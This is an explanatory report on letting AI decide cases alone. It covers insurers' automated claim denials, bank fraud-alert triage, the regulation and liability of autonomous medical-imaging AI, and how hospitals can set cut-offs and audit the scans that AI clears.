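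According to another document, only an estimated 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid for it.

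Cigna called ProPublica's report "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after patients had received their care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using the process both to pay for common, low-cost tests and to decide whether some of them were medically necessary. Medical Economics (2023) reports that Cigna could not confirm that PxDx had affected the first two plaintiffs.

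In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the lawsuit against Cigna continue. According to Courthouse News, he found that the patients had adequately argued that a medical director who only "pushes the button" does not give the review their plans promise. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court in October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people.

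UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over a different tool, nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target leaves staff little room to correct the software. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

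Reports often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The lawsuit bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversals are very weak evidence of how many of the other denials were wrong.

Figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of American public insurance for older people, give a rough lower limit on the share of denials that were wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these plans denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals reversed roughly 10% of all denials. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share of wrong denials would be about 98%. Appeals data alone cannot narrow that range,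 and the figures include denials made without an algorithm.

An organisation that requires a professional to sign each denial should record how long the reviewer spends on each case and how often the reviewer overrules the software. If reviewers take a second per case and almost never disagree, the software is making the decision, regardless of the written procedure.

### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

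A bank's software scores each payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Payments with low scores go through, and analysts review the suspicious ones. To detect money laundering, the software usually searches for suspicious patterns across many transactions, and an analyst decides whether to close each alert or investigate further.

The number of analysts often determines the cut-off score for human review. Suppose a bank scores 1 million payments a day and has 10 analysts who can each check 40. It can review 400 payments, so the cut-off is the score of the 400th most suspicious one. If criminals launch a wave of attacks the next day and 800 payments score that high, the bank has to raise the cut-off and let through 400 payments that it would have checked the day before.

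Most alerts are probably false, but reliable figures are scarce. People often claim that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, which would mean that an analyst who checks 40 alerts a day finds 2 real ones. Irwin (2026) repeats the figure in *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem*, but he works for a company that sells identity checks, and the figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. A survey of Nordic banks by the consultancy EY found that high rates of false alerts remain a serious problem and that the banks expect more alerts over the next two years.

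The share of false alerts also depends on the cut-off. A bank that lowers it will catch more crime but also raise more false alerts, so a high share can reflect a bank's caution as well as poor software.

Software can reduce the load by closing some alerts without an analyst, which is a form of autonomous clearing. In a simple version, fixed rules raise the alerts, for example whenever a customer moves an unusually large sum. A second program scores each alert by how closely it resembles those that analysts have closed in the past, and closes the ones that score above a cut-off. Like a router trained on professionals' opinions, the program will copy the analysts' mistakes, such as closing alerts for one kind of money laundering as harmless.

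### When a review is worth its cost

Instead of letting staff numbers set the cut-off, a bank can compare the benefit of each review with its cost. It should refer a payment to an analyst when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, d is the chance that the review catches the fraud, and c is the cost of the review, which is $12 in the table.

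| Payment | p | L | d | p × L × d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small online purchase | 30% | $60 | 80% | $14.40 | Refer |
| Larger online purchase | 5% | $200 | 80% | $8 | Let through |
| Bank transfer | 1% | $5,000 | 80% | $40 | Refer |
| Bank transfer that the customer insists is genuine | 1% | $5,000 | 20% | $10 | Let through |

The bank transfer in the third row is worth reviewing even though it is 99% likely to be legitimate. A single cut-off on the probability of fraud would not work here, because any cut-off low enough to catch the transfer would also send the analyst the $200 purchase. Under the rule, a high share of false alerts can be acceptable when the sums are large.

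In the last row, a fraudster may have persuaded the customer to make the payment, so phoning the customer reveals little. The expected loss is still $50. A better check, such as holding the transfer for a day, might be worth its cost even though the ordinary review is not.

The rule leaves out the harm of blocking honest payments. Suppose analysts wrongly block 2% of the honest payments they review, and each mistake costs the bank $200 in lost business. This adds $2.80 to the cost of reviewing the small purchase, enough to make the review no longer worthwhile. It adds about $4 to the cost of reviewing the transfer, which is still worth reviewing. The rule also assumes that unreviewed payments go through. If fraud is very likely, the bank may do better to block the payment automatically and leave the customer to dispute it.

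When more payments pass the test than analysts can review, the analysts should start with those where a review saves the most money. Suppose reviewing the last payment they reach each day saves $30. Another analyst could review 40 more for $480 and prevent losses of up to $1,200, so the bank has too few analysts.

The same arithmetic explains why Cigna used to pay for cheap tests without reviewing the claims. If half of the claims for a $350 test were unjustified and a $300 review caught all of them, each review would save only $175 on average, less than it cost. When a denial costs the insurer almost nothing, it gains by refusing nearly any doubtful claim. The rule leaves out the harm a wrong denial does to the patient, so an insurer that applies it to denials has to add that harm to the calculation. The rule is also hard to apply to money laundering, because the bank itself may lose nothing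 when dirty money passes through. L then has to stand for harm to other people or for a possible fine.

### Sharing alerts among analysts

A bank also has to decide which analyst gets which alert. The deferral rules in the previous section send a case to whoever is most likely to get it right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these rules fail when one analyst is better than the others at everything, because they would send that person every alert.

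Suppose a senior and a junior analyst can each take 100 alerts, and there are 100 easy alerts and 100 hard ones. The senior analyst is right on 98% of the easy alerts and 90% of the hard ones, and the junior on 95% and 70%. Together they get 168 alerts right if the senior takes the easy ones, and 185 if the senior takes the hard ones. The senior should therefore take the hard alerts, despite being better at both kinds, because the junior is almost as good on the easy ones.

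Finding the best way to divide thousands of alerts among dozens of analysts requires software. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes a method for assigning applications that a fraud model has already flagged. It handles the alerts in batches, limits how many each analyst can take from a batch, and looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors. Rejecting an honest applicant and accepting a fraudulent one have different costs, and a bank may not know their exact ratio. The paper therefore tests the method at its main estimate of the ratio, at a fifth of that estimate and at five times that estimate.

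The main obstacle is a lack of realistic data, since few organisations have large sets of alerts that many analysts have judged. As a substitute, *FiFAR* (2023) provides a public fraud dataset with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts who differ in their behaviour. It also compares the performance and fairness of three referral methods in 300 scenarios. Two of the methods estimate how well each analyst will do, while the third just sends people the cases the AI is least sure about. All three respect limits on each analyst's workload.

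Such tests can compare methods under controlled conditions, but a simulated analyst makes only the kinds of mistakes its designers built in. A bank would have to measure its own staff's mistakes before it could expect similar results.

### Errors that leave no label

A system can learn from a case only if the outcome is known, and often the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of a card purchase. If the bank approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder will probably complain, but if the bank declines a purchase, nobody learns whether it was legitimate.

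Automatic declines can make a mistake permanent. Suppose a bank's software declines every purchase from an online shop because the first few were fraudulent. No later purchase goes through, so the bank never collects evidence that most of the shop's customers are honest. Retraining the software on approved purchases will not help, because none of them come from that shop. The bank's reports may even show falling fraud losses.

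Each of the systems described here lacks different outcomes.

| Decision | How an error comes to light | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurer accepts an applicant without tests | Early death, often many years later | Most errors, for the first years |
| Life insurer refuses an applicant | Rarely | Healthy people whom it refused |
| Health insurer denies a claim | Successful appeal | Wrong denials that nobody appeals |
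| Bank approves a card payment | Cardholder's complaint | Fraud that the cardholder overlooks |
| Bank declines a card payment | Customer's complaint, if any | Honest payments that the customer abandons |
| Bank closes a money-laundering alert | Later police investigation, if any | Most missed money laundering |

The money laundering alerts in the last row are the hardest for software to learn from. Card fraud victims can spot the fraud on their statements and report it, but usually nobody reports money laundering to the bank. The only label on most of these alerts is the analyst's decision, so software that agrees with the analysts will look accurate even when the analysts are wrong.

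A bank doesn't learn whether the purchases it declined were fraudulent. It can partly work around this by predicting how much money each decision will make or lose, instead of whether the purchase is fraudulent. It records a gain for each honest purchase it approved, a loss for each fraudulent one it approved, and zero for each purchase it declined. It can then compare decisions without guessing which declined purchases were fraudulent, but it still has no evidence of how purchases like those would have turned out if approved.

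Getting that evidence requires treating a few randomly chosen cases differently, as life insurers do with holdouts. A bank that declines 1,000 small purchases a day, worth $40 each, could approve 10 at random. If 6 were fraudulent, the experiment would cost $240 that day, and the other 4 would suggest that the bank was turning away about 400 honest purchases a day. Ten purchases are too few to rely on, but a month of them would give a useful estimate.

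A health insurer can do the same by having doctors fully review a random sample of denied claims, whether or not the patients appeal. A bank can't let suspicious transactions through as an experiment, but it can have analysts investigate a random sample of the alerts that its anti-money-laundering software closed. The analysts should not know that the software closed these alerts, because knowing could lead them to close the alerts too.

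## Checking which decisions the law lets AI make alone

A workflow can do well in every trial and still be illegal. A hospital needs software that regulators have authorised for the planned use, and must also check whether another law reserves the decision for a professional. Insurers and lenders rarely need authorisation for their software, but laws on data protection and insurance limit what they can automate.

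### What American device authorisation covers

The FDA authorises each product for a stated use. Its categories for image software differ mainly in how much they leave to a clinician.

| Software | What it may do | What it leaves to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Marking software | Mark suspicious places on an image | Reviewing the image and making the diagnosis |
| Diagnostic aids for suspected cancer | Assess how suspicious a lesion looks | The diagnosis and the patient's care |
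| Triage software | Move urgent cases forward and alert a clinician | Reading every case, flagged or not |
| Retinal diagnostic software | Check eye images for disease and give a result | Examining the patients it refers |

According to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, the FDA does not intend marking software to replace a radiologist's review or to sort cases. The FDA's *Product Classification* also restricts triage software, which may pass on only a case's priority and an alert from its image analysis. The absence of an alert therefore does not count as a normal result. A hospital that left unflagged scans unread would be using the software for a purpose the FDA had not assessed.

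IDx-DR, the eye-disease software, came to market through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on sale. In *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, the FDA put the software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and created the retinal category. Later makers only had to show that their products were equivalent to an existing one. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk among the companies that have done so.

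Triage software is also in class II, as the FDA (2020) confirmed when it added this type of software to its regulations. A buyer therefore can't tell from the class whether software can act alone, and has to read the authorised use. American device law has no general ban on leaving cases unread by a person, since the FDA let AutoPap do this with some cervical slides in 1998.

Companies' announcements can make a product sound closer to approval than it is. An FDA "breakthrough" designation speeds up the agency's review of a product but does not permit the company to sell it. Aidoc (2026) announced this designation in June 2026 for software that drafts chest X-ray reports, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced it for a rival product in November. In Aidoc's design, a clinician still gives final approval to each report.

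### Mammograms in the United States

Mammograms have stricter rules than other images. eCFR's *Quality standards*, the government's online text of the rules as of July 2026, requires a written report on every examination, with the name of the physician who interpreted it. That physician needs a state medical licence, at least 60 hours of education in mammography, and supervised experience with at least 240 examinations. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years.

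Software cannot meet these conditions, so an American clinic must have a person read every mammogram, however accurate its AI is. The rules would have to change before radiologists could read only the mammograms that AI flags, as the head of New York's public hospitals has proposed.

Clinics can still use AI marks and AI-first triage. They can also put low-scoring mammograms at the back of the queue, as long as each woman receives her results within 30 days of the examination. If the result is suspicious, she must receive it within 7 days of the final interpretation.

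A second problem is that radiologists might read too few mammograms to stay qualified if AI were allowed to clear some. If AI cleared the same share of scans as in the AITIC trial, a radiologist who now reads 2,000 mammograms in two years would read about 730, well below the minimum of 960. A clinic could give the remaining work to fewer radiologists. It could also have several radiologists read the same scans, since shared readings count toward the minimum, but this would use up some of the time saved.

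### X-rays in Britain and the European Union

Under British law, only trained human operators can be responsible for evaluating an X-ray or other exposure to ionising radiation, according to the NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*. AI can support their decisions but cannot replace them.

The operator does not have to be a radiologist. The Society of Radiographers' briefing *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* explains that radiographers can do this work with suitable training. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* gives the example of a senior nurse who evaluates X-rays in a minor injuries unit, with training and the employer's authorisation. A hospital short of radiologists can therefore train other staff, which may be more realistic than waiting for the law to change.

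These regulations apply only to radiation, so they do not cover photographs of skin or eyes. This helps explain why, in England, DERM can discharge patients with skin lesions but chest X-ray software cannot clear X-rays. Storey and colleagues propose that hospitals move X-rays the AI rates normal to the back of the queue, which the regulations allow because a person still evaluates each one.

The same regulations already let one person be responsible for decisions about patients they never see. Before a patient has a scan, a practitioner must judge that the benefit outweighs the radiation risk. The practitioner can write criteria for this judgement, and a radiographer can then approve any request that meets them. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' guide, the practitioner who issued the criteria remains responsible for justifying every scan approved under them. Requests outside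 the criteria go back to a practitioner. Lawmakers could use a similar model for clearing scans, with a named doctor responsible for the AI's cut-off. At present, however, only trained staff may apply the criteria, so software cannot replace them under this model.

In the EU, a 2013 directive on radiation protection makes a practitioner responsible for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of its result. The directive does not specify whether the practitioner must look at every image, and each country applies it through its own laws, so interpretations can differ. This may be why ChestLink reports normal X-rays on its own at the Lithuanian clinic but not in Leiden.

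### What a European certificate permits

A CE certificate lets a company sell a medical device throughout the EU for a stated purpose. Software goes into a higher risk class if a wrong decision based on it could do more harm. As in the United States, the class does not show whether the software may act alone. Vara's software for clearing mammograms is in class IIb, while DERM is in class III, the highest.

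One product can be certified for several uses. Vara's AI was already certified as an independent second reader before it received its 2026 certificate for clearing normal scans. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the new certificate covers only organised screening. This means a clinic could not rely on it to clear the mammogram of a woman who had found a lump. At least one radiologist must read every scan that the AI does not clear.

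A screening programme still needs its own country's permission to leave scans unread, and Vara acknowledges that some national guidelines do not yet allow this. Those who write the guidelines can consider a certified product, but they do not have to accept it.

From August 2028, the EU AI Act will add a duty of human oversight for AI in medical devices that need outside certification, because it counts such AI as high-risk. The people who oversee the software must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision.

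Vara presents its monitoring system as a way to meet this duty. Automatic monitoring can help the people in charge but cannot replace them. The Act also requires the organisation using the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A screening programme would need to name someone able to investigate warnings, and to switch off clearing even when the monitor shows no fault.

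### Utah's prescription pilot

American states decide who may prescribe medicines, and normally only licensed professionals can. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that relaxed state rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. The AI asks patients about their medicines and health, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

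The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes addictive painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI can only renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. This resembles straight-through processing in insurance, but a wrong renewal can directly harm the patient, for example if they have developed kidney disease since the first prescription.

Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the AI renews those medicines alone. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The initial check can catch an AI that often makes mistakes, but it is too small to establish that serious errors are rare. The state would need to keep sampling renewals after the AI starts to act alone.

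### Where professional bodies stand

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" in Britain. The college expects that such systems could play a larger role in time, and argues that regulators should demand more evidence the more independently an AI acts and the more its output affects patients. It also wants regulators to review significant software updates and the NHS to build a national system for reporting AI errors.

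The college's members have reason to be cautious. In its survey, 56% of British radiology departments said AI had not changed their workload, and 37% said it had increased it. These departments mostly use AI to assist people, so the figures are weak evidence about letting AI handle some cases alone, which would remove whole readings. But they are a reason not to assume that buying AI will save a department time.

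In a joint statement in SoR's *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), three British bodies representing radiologists, radiographers and medical physicists similarly ask for clear regulation and a trained, properly funded workforce. In the United States, the American College of Radiology and RSNA told the FDA in 2020 that it was too early to be confident that autonomous AI in radiology was safe. That judgement predates MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC, although only AITIC tested leaving scans unread.

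Diabetes specialists have been more willing than radiologists to accept AI that acts alone. The American Diabetes Association's standards of care recognise FDA-authorised AI as an alternative way to screen for diabetic eye disease. The difference is understandable, since many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye check, while women who attend breast screening already have someone to read their scans. Radiologists also stand to lose work to such software, so their objections should be judged on their evidence.

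### Credit, insurance and denied care

Outside medical devices, the law often treats approvals and refusals differently. The table shows what four important sets of rules allow.

| Rules | What software may decide alone | When a person must take part | What counts as involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | Minor decisions, and significant ones that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to | For other significant decisions, and when someone challenges a decision made under a contract or with consent | Real authority and competence to change the result |
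| UK data protection law after the 2025 changes | Most significant decisions, with safeguards | When someone asks, and for most significant decisions that use health or other sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision |
| California's health insurance law | Approvals | Before any denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | A qualified clinician considers the treating doctor's advice and the patient's own history |
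| US rules for Medicare Advantage plans | Approvals | Before any denial on grounds of medical necessity | A clinician with relevant expertise assesses the individual patient |

A decision is significant under Article 22 if it has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree. The standard example is an automatic refusal of an online loan application. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the rule still applies when an employee makes only a token check of the decision.

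In 2023 the EU's highest court extended this protection in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the company had calculated the score, it refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The court saw that this argument would leave the applicant without protection. The bank couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision made by the bank. The judges therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They did not set a numerical test, but the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

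The ruling matters to any organisation that buys scores from another company. If an insurer's underwriters almost always follow a supplier's risk score, Article 22 may cover the score even if it is called "advice". The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors approve nearly everything an AI recommends, though the ruling concerned credit.

Even where a contract requires an automatic decision, Article 22 allows software to base it on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European life insurer therefore needs one or the other to decide applications automatically from medical records. It is less clear whether clearing a mammogram counts as a significant decision. European guidance treats decisions about access to health services as significant, and a woman whose scan the AI clears will get no further tests.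 A screening programme should settle this point before it lets AI clear scans alone, because it may have to ask every woman for consent and have people read the scans of those who refuse.

Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender can now refuse an applicant automatically without qualifying for one of the EU's three exceptions, but it must tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. The strict rule still applies to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. The Act defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and the government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

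From December 2027, the EU AI Act will also impose its high-risk duties on software that assesses people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category, but a bank that automatically blocks a customer's account for suspected fraud must still consider Article 22 of the GDPR, because losing access to an account can have serious effects. Since November 2026, a separate EU directive on consumer credit has given borrowers a right to human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

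US federal law does not require a person to make a credit decision, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. A lender must therefore be able to work out why its software rejected someone, which can rule out a model that nobody can explain.

California's law on medical claims, in effect since January 2025, requires a clinician for every denial on medical grounds and prohibits AI that judges a patient only by data on groups of other patients. Texas also bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent judgement. None of these rules stops an insurer from letting software approve claims.

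State laws leave a large gap, because federal law prevents states from regulating plans in which an employer pays the claims itself. These plans cover roughly two-thirds of American workers who get health insurance through an employer. An insurer that manages such a plan in California may therefore follow different rules for two patients with the same illness if only one of them is in such a plan.

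The agency that runs Medicare has explained that, under federal rules for Medicare Advantage, a plan may use an algorithm to help with a decision but cannot end a patient's rehabilitation just because software predicted a shorter stay. The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that predictions were used this way. A plan may still use the prediction as a starting point, so the effect of the guidance depends largely on whether staff have the time and freedom to depart from it.

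### Who is liable when nobody read the case

If a radiologist misses a cancer on a scan, the patient can argue that the radiologist was negligent, but if the AI cleared the scan, there may be no radiologist to blame. The patient could claim against the hospital for choosing unsuitable software, setting a bad cut-off or failing to monitor the software. The patient could also claim against the manufacturer for defects in the product.

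Courts have decided few such cases. The Royal College of Radiologists lists several proposals for Britain, including splitting liability between the manufacturer and either the hospital or the government, and making the manufacturer solely liable when AI acts alone. Some of the college's members believe a clinician will always bear some responsibility. According to Pulse Today, England's care regulator warns that accountability can be unclear when AI goes wrong in general practice.

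The American Medical Association's policy is that companies selling autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors and carry insurance. This gives the companies a financial reason to improve the software, whose weaknesses they know better than a family doctor does. But they can't control whether a clinic takes poor photographs or ignores a referral, so the clinic should remain liable for those mistakes.

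A new EU directive makes it easier to claim against manufacturers for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one. A patient still has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. An AI that works as designed can still miss 3% of cancers, so a single missed cancer does not prove a defect.

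The patient also has to show that the mistake caused harm. If an AI clears a scan with a small, slow-growing cancer and the next screen finds it, earlier treatment might have made no difference. A hospital should keep the scan, the AI's score, and the software version and cut-off in use that day. Without those records, neither the patient nor the hospital can show whether the software failed or worked within its known error rate.

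Contracts can settle some of these questions in advance. A hospital should ask who pays when the AI misses a case but is still within its advertised error rate, when the hospital has changed the cut-off, and when the AI accepts an image it should have rejected. A manufacturer's promise to cover "software faults" may cover very little, because the AI can miss a cancer without any fault in the code.

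### How payment affects the choice

Payment rules can discourage an arrangement that the law allows. American insurers usually pay one fee for taking an image and another for a physician's interpretation. Suppose a radiology practice earned $10 for interpreting each chest X-ray, and the law let an AI costing $2 per X-ray clear some of them without a radiologist. If the AI read 1,000 X-rays and cleared 200, the practice would lose $2,000 in fees and spend $2,000 on the AI. It would gain only if its radiologists could use the time saved to earn more than $4,000 from other work.

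A hospital that pays its radiologists a salary would lose no fees and could use the time saved to reduce its backlog. Publicly funded screening programmes are often in this position, so they have more reason than an American practice to consider letting AI clear cases alone.

A separate payment can make autonomous AI worthwhile. Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code for eye checks in which AI gives the result without a specialist. A family practice can now earn money from a check for which it previously had to send patients elsewhere. The payment does not depend on a physician's interpretation, so the practice has no financial reason to add one.

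Paying companies for savings creates a different incentive. In January 2026, Medicare began a programme called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when they stop unnecessary care. Only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment, but the clinician works for a company that earns more when it refuses more. Medicare's checks on the companies therefore matter more to patients than the clinician's licence. Medicare says it will check the companies' decisions and adjust their payments for quality.

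### What a required signature achieves

The argument for requiring a signature is that a named professional will check the AI's decision and answer for it. Some evidence supports this. The dermatologists who caught four cancers among DERM's proposed discharges looked at the photographs, had the authority to disagree and often did.

Other evidence shows that a signature can be weak evidence that a doctor reviewed the case. At the pace ProPublica reported, Cigna's doctors needed only about 100 hours to sign two months of denials. At 10 minutes per case, the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. A regulator could learn a lot from this calculation without opening any patient files.

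Professionals who do review a case can also follow the AI too closely, as inexperienced radiologists did in the experiment with false mammography suggestions. Their signatures would have met a rule that requires only a qualified reader. The American mammography rules set detailed standards for a physician's training, but no minimum time for each mammogram. California's law addresses the problem more directly by specifying what the clinician must consider before denying care, though an insurer could still comply on paper by giving the clinician a box to tick for each item.

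A rule that requires a proper review can protect patients even when the reviewer rarely disagrees with the software, because it makes refusals more expensive. For example, a proper review of each nerve-test denial would probably have cost Cigna more than the denial saved. The rule protects patients less when treatments are expensive, because an insurer can still save money by refusing after paying for the review.

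A rule that a professional must review every AI decision works against patients where there are too few professionals to do the reviews. A tuberculosis programme in a district without radiologists might have to stop screening if every X-ray needed a doctor's signature. The rule would prevent some of the AI's mistakes, but only because no one would be screened.

A signature on a report can also mislead patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* requires a report to give its author's name, professional status and registration number. A patient who sees those details will assume the author examined the scan. If a hospital gives a radiologist two seconds to approve each AI report, the patient gets false reassurance, and the radiologist may take the blame for errors that nobody could have caught in that time. A report stating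 that only software assessed the scan would at least let the patient and the family doctor decide whether to ask for a second look.

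## Setting the cut-off and auditing the cases nobody reads

When nobody reads the scans that an AI clears, a hospital will not come across the AI's mistakes in its daily work. The hospital has to decide in advance how many mistakes it can accept, then audit the cleared scans to find them. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans, 60 of which show disease, and the AI clears 6,000, including 3 of the 60. Radiologists can then find at most 57 of the 60, so sensitivity cannot exceed 95%. If they find 90% of the 57, overall sensitivity is 85.5%.

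### Agreeing on a tolerable number of misses

Clearing 6,000 scans at random would have missed about 36 of the 60, so the AI selects scans well. Whether 3 misses are acceptable depends on how dangerous the disease is, how soon the patient will have another scan and what the hospital does with the time saved. Those are judgements about harm, so the people responsible for the service should make them with clinicians and patients before a supplier proposes a setting. In the British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the trial's managers set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy at 5 percentage points before the work began. Two members of a patient group sat on the steering committee.

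The limit should be a share of all diseased patients, such as 3 in every 60, rather than a negative predictive value, which is 99.95% for this AI but would be 99.4% even if scans were cleared at random. The hospital should also estimate how many of the 3 its radiologists would have found. If they would have missed one anyway, clearing leads to two additional missed diagnoses and saves radiologists from reading 6,000 scans.

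### Choosing the cut-off on local scans

To choose a cut-off, the hospital runs the AI on past scans with known outcomes, sorts them by score and counts the diseased scans below each possible cut-off. In the example, the results might look like this.

| Scans cleared | Diseased scans among them | Highest possible sensitivity | Extra scans cleared per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 98.3% | – |
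| 6,000 | 3 | 95.0% | 1,000 |
| 7,500 | 8 | 86.7% | 300 |

A hospital that tolerates 3 misses in 60 diseased scans would choose the middle row. But 60 scans give only a rough estimate, and the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Adding diseased scans from earlier years would narrow that range. If the AI clears 15 out of 300, for example, the range is about 3% to 8%. The hospital still needs an ordinary run of scans to learn what share of them the AI will clear.

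A cut-off that works on one machine can fail on another. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the study compared a shared cut-off of 23 with a separate one for each machine.

| Machine | Scans flagged at 23 | Screening-detected cancers not flagged at 23 | Machine's own cut-off | Cancers not flagged at that cut-off |
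|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

On the Philips machine, the shared cut-off would have cleared more than a third of the cancers that radiologists found. A lower cut-off helped but would still have cleared 8 of 33, which is a poor result, and the researchers suggest that a service may have to stop using an AI on some machines. The supplier had trained the AI mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the problem. The separate cut-offs probably look better than they are, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same scans, with only 21 to 74 cancers per machine.

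Blum and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, there are 166 healthy women for each one with cancer, so this common method implicitly treats one missed cancer as equal in harm to 166 false alarms. If the disease were twice as common, a miss would count for about half as much. A hospital that has agreed on a tolerable number of misses should use that number to set its cut-off instead.

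### Running the AI silently, then in stages

In a silent trial, the AI scores live scans while radiologists read every one without seeing its output. The hospital should use the trial to count the diseased scans that the AI would have cleared. It should also record, for each machine, the share of scans the AI clears and the share it can't process.

The British study included a silent trial at 12 London sites, which exposed a badly set cut-off that the researchers had based on scans from around 2016. Two weeks into the trial, in late 2023, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the AI to stay within 2 percentage points of the first reader, so they made the cut-offs stricter. The gap shrank to 2.0 points at the first service but was still 5.3 at the second. Newer mammography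 machines probably contributed. In the older scans, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

Two weeks were enough to show that the AI flagged too many women, but measuring how much disease it misses takes far longer. The whole London trial covered 9,266 women and 73 cancers found at screening. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent trial in Birmingham, where the human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. An AI that misses 5% of cancers would miss about 4 in a trial of that size.

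A silent trial can also reveal practical obstacles. In Britain, the national screening software could not accept the AI's results automatically, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed used paper to move cases between steps.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published trials but no formal guidelines for running one. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. A hospital that asks a supplier for silent-trial results should ask how the supplier established the correct answers.

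Nobody acts on the AI's output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show how staff will behave once the AI's decisions take effect. The hospital can find this out by going live in stages.

1. For the first few months, the AI sorts the scans, but a radiologist still reads the 6,000 it would clear, after the more urgent ones and without seeing its verdict.
2. The AI then clears only the 4,000 lowest-scoring scans in every 10,000.
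3. If misses stay within the agreed limit, it clears 6,000.

### How little a random audit finds

Once the AI clears scans on its own, radiologists have to read a sample of them, much as life insurers test a random few of the applicants who qualified to skip testing. The radiologists should read the sampled scans before the results go out, so that those patients benefit from the check.

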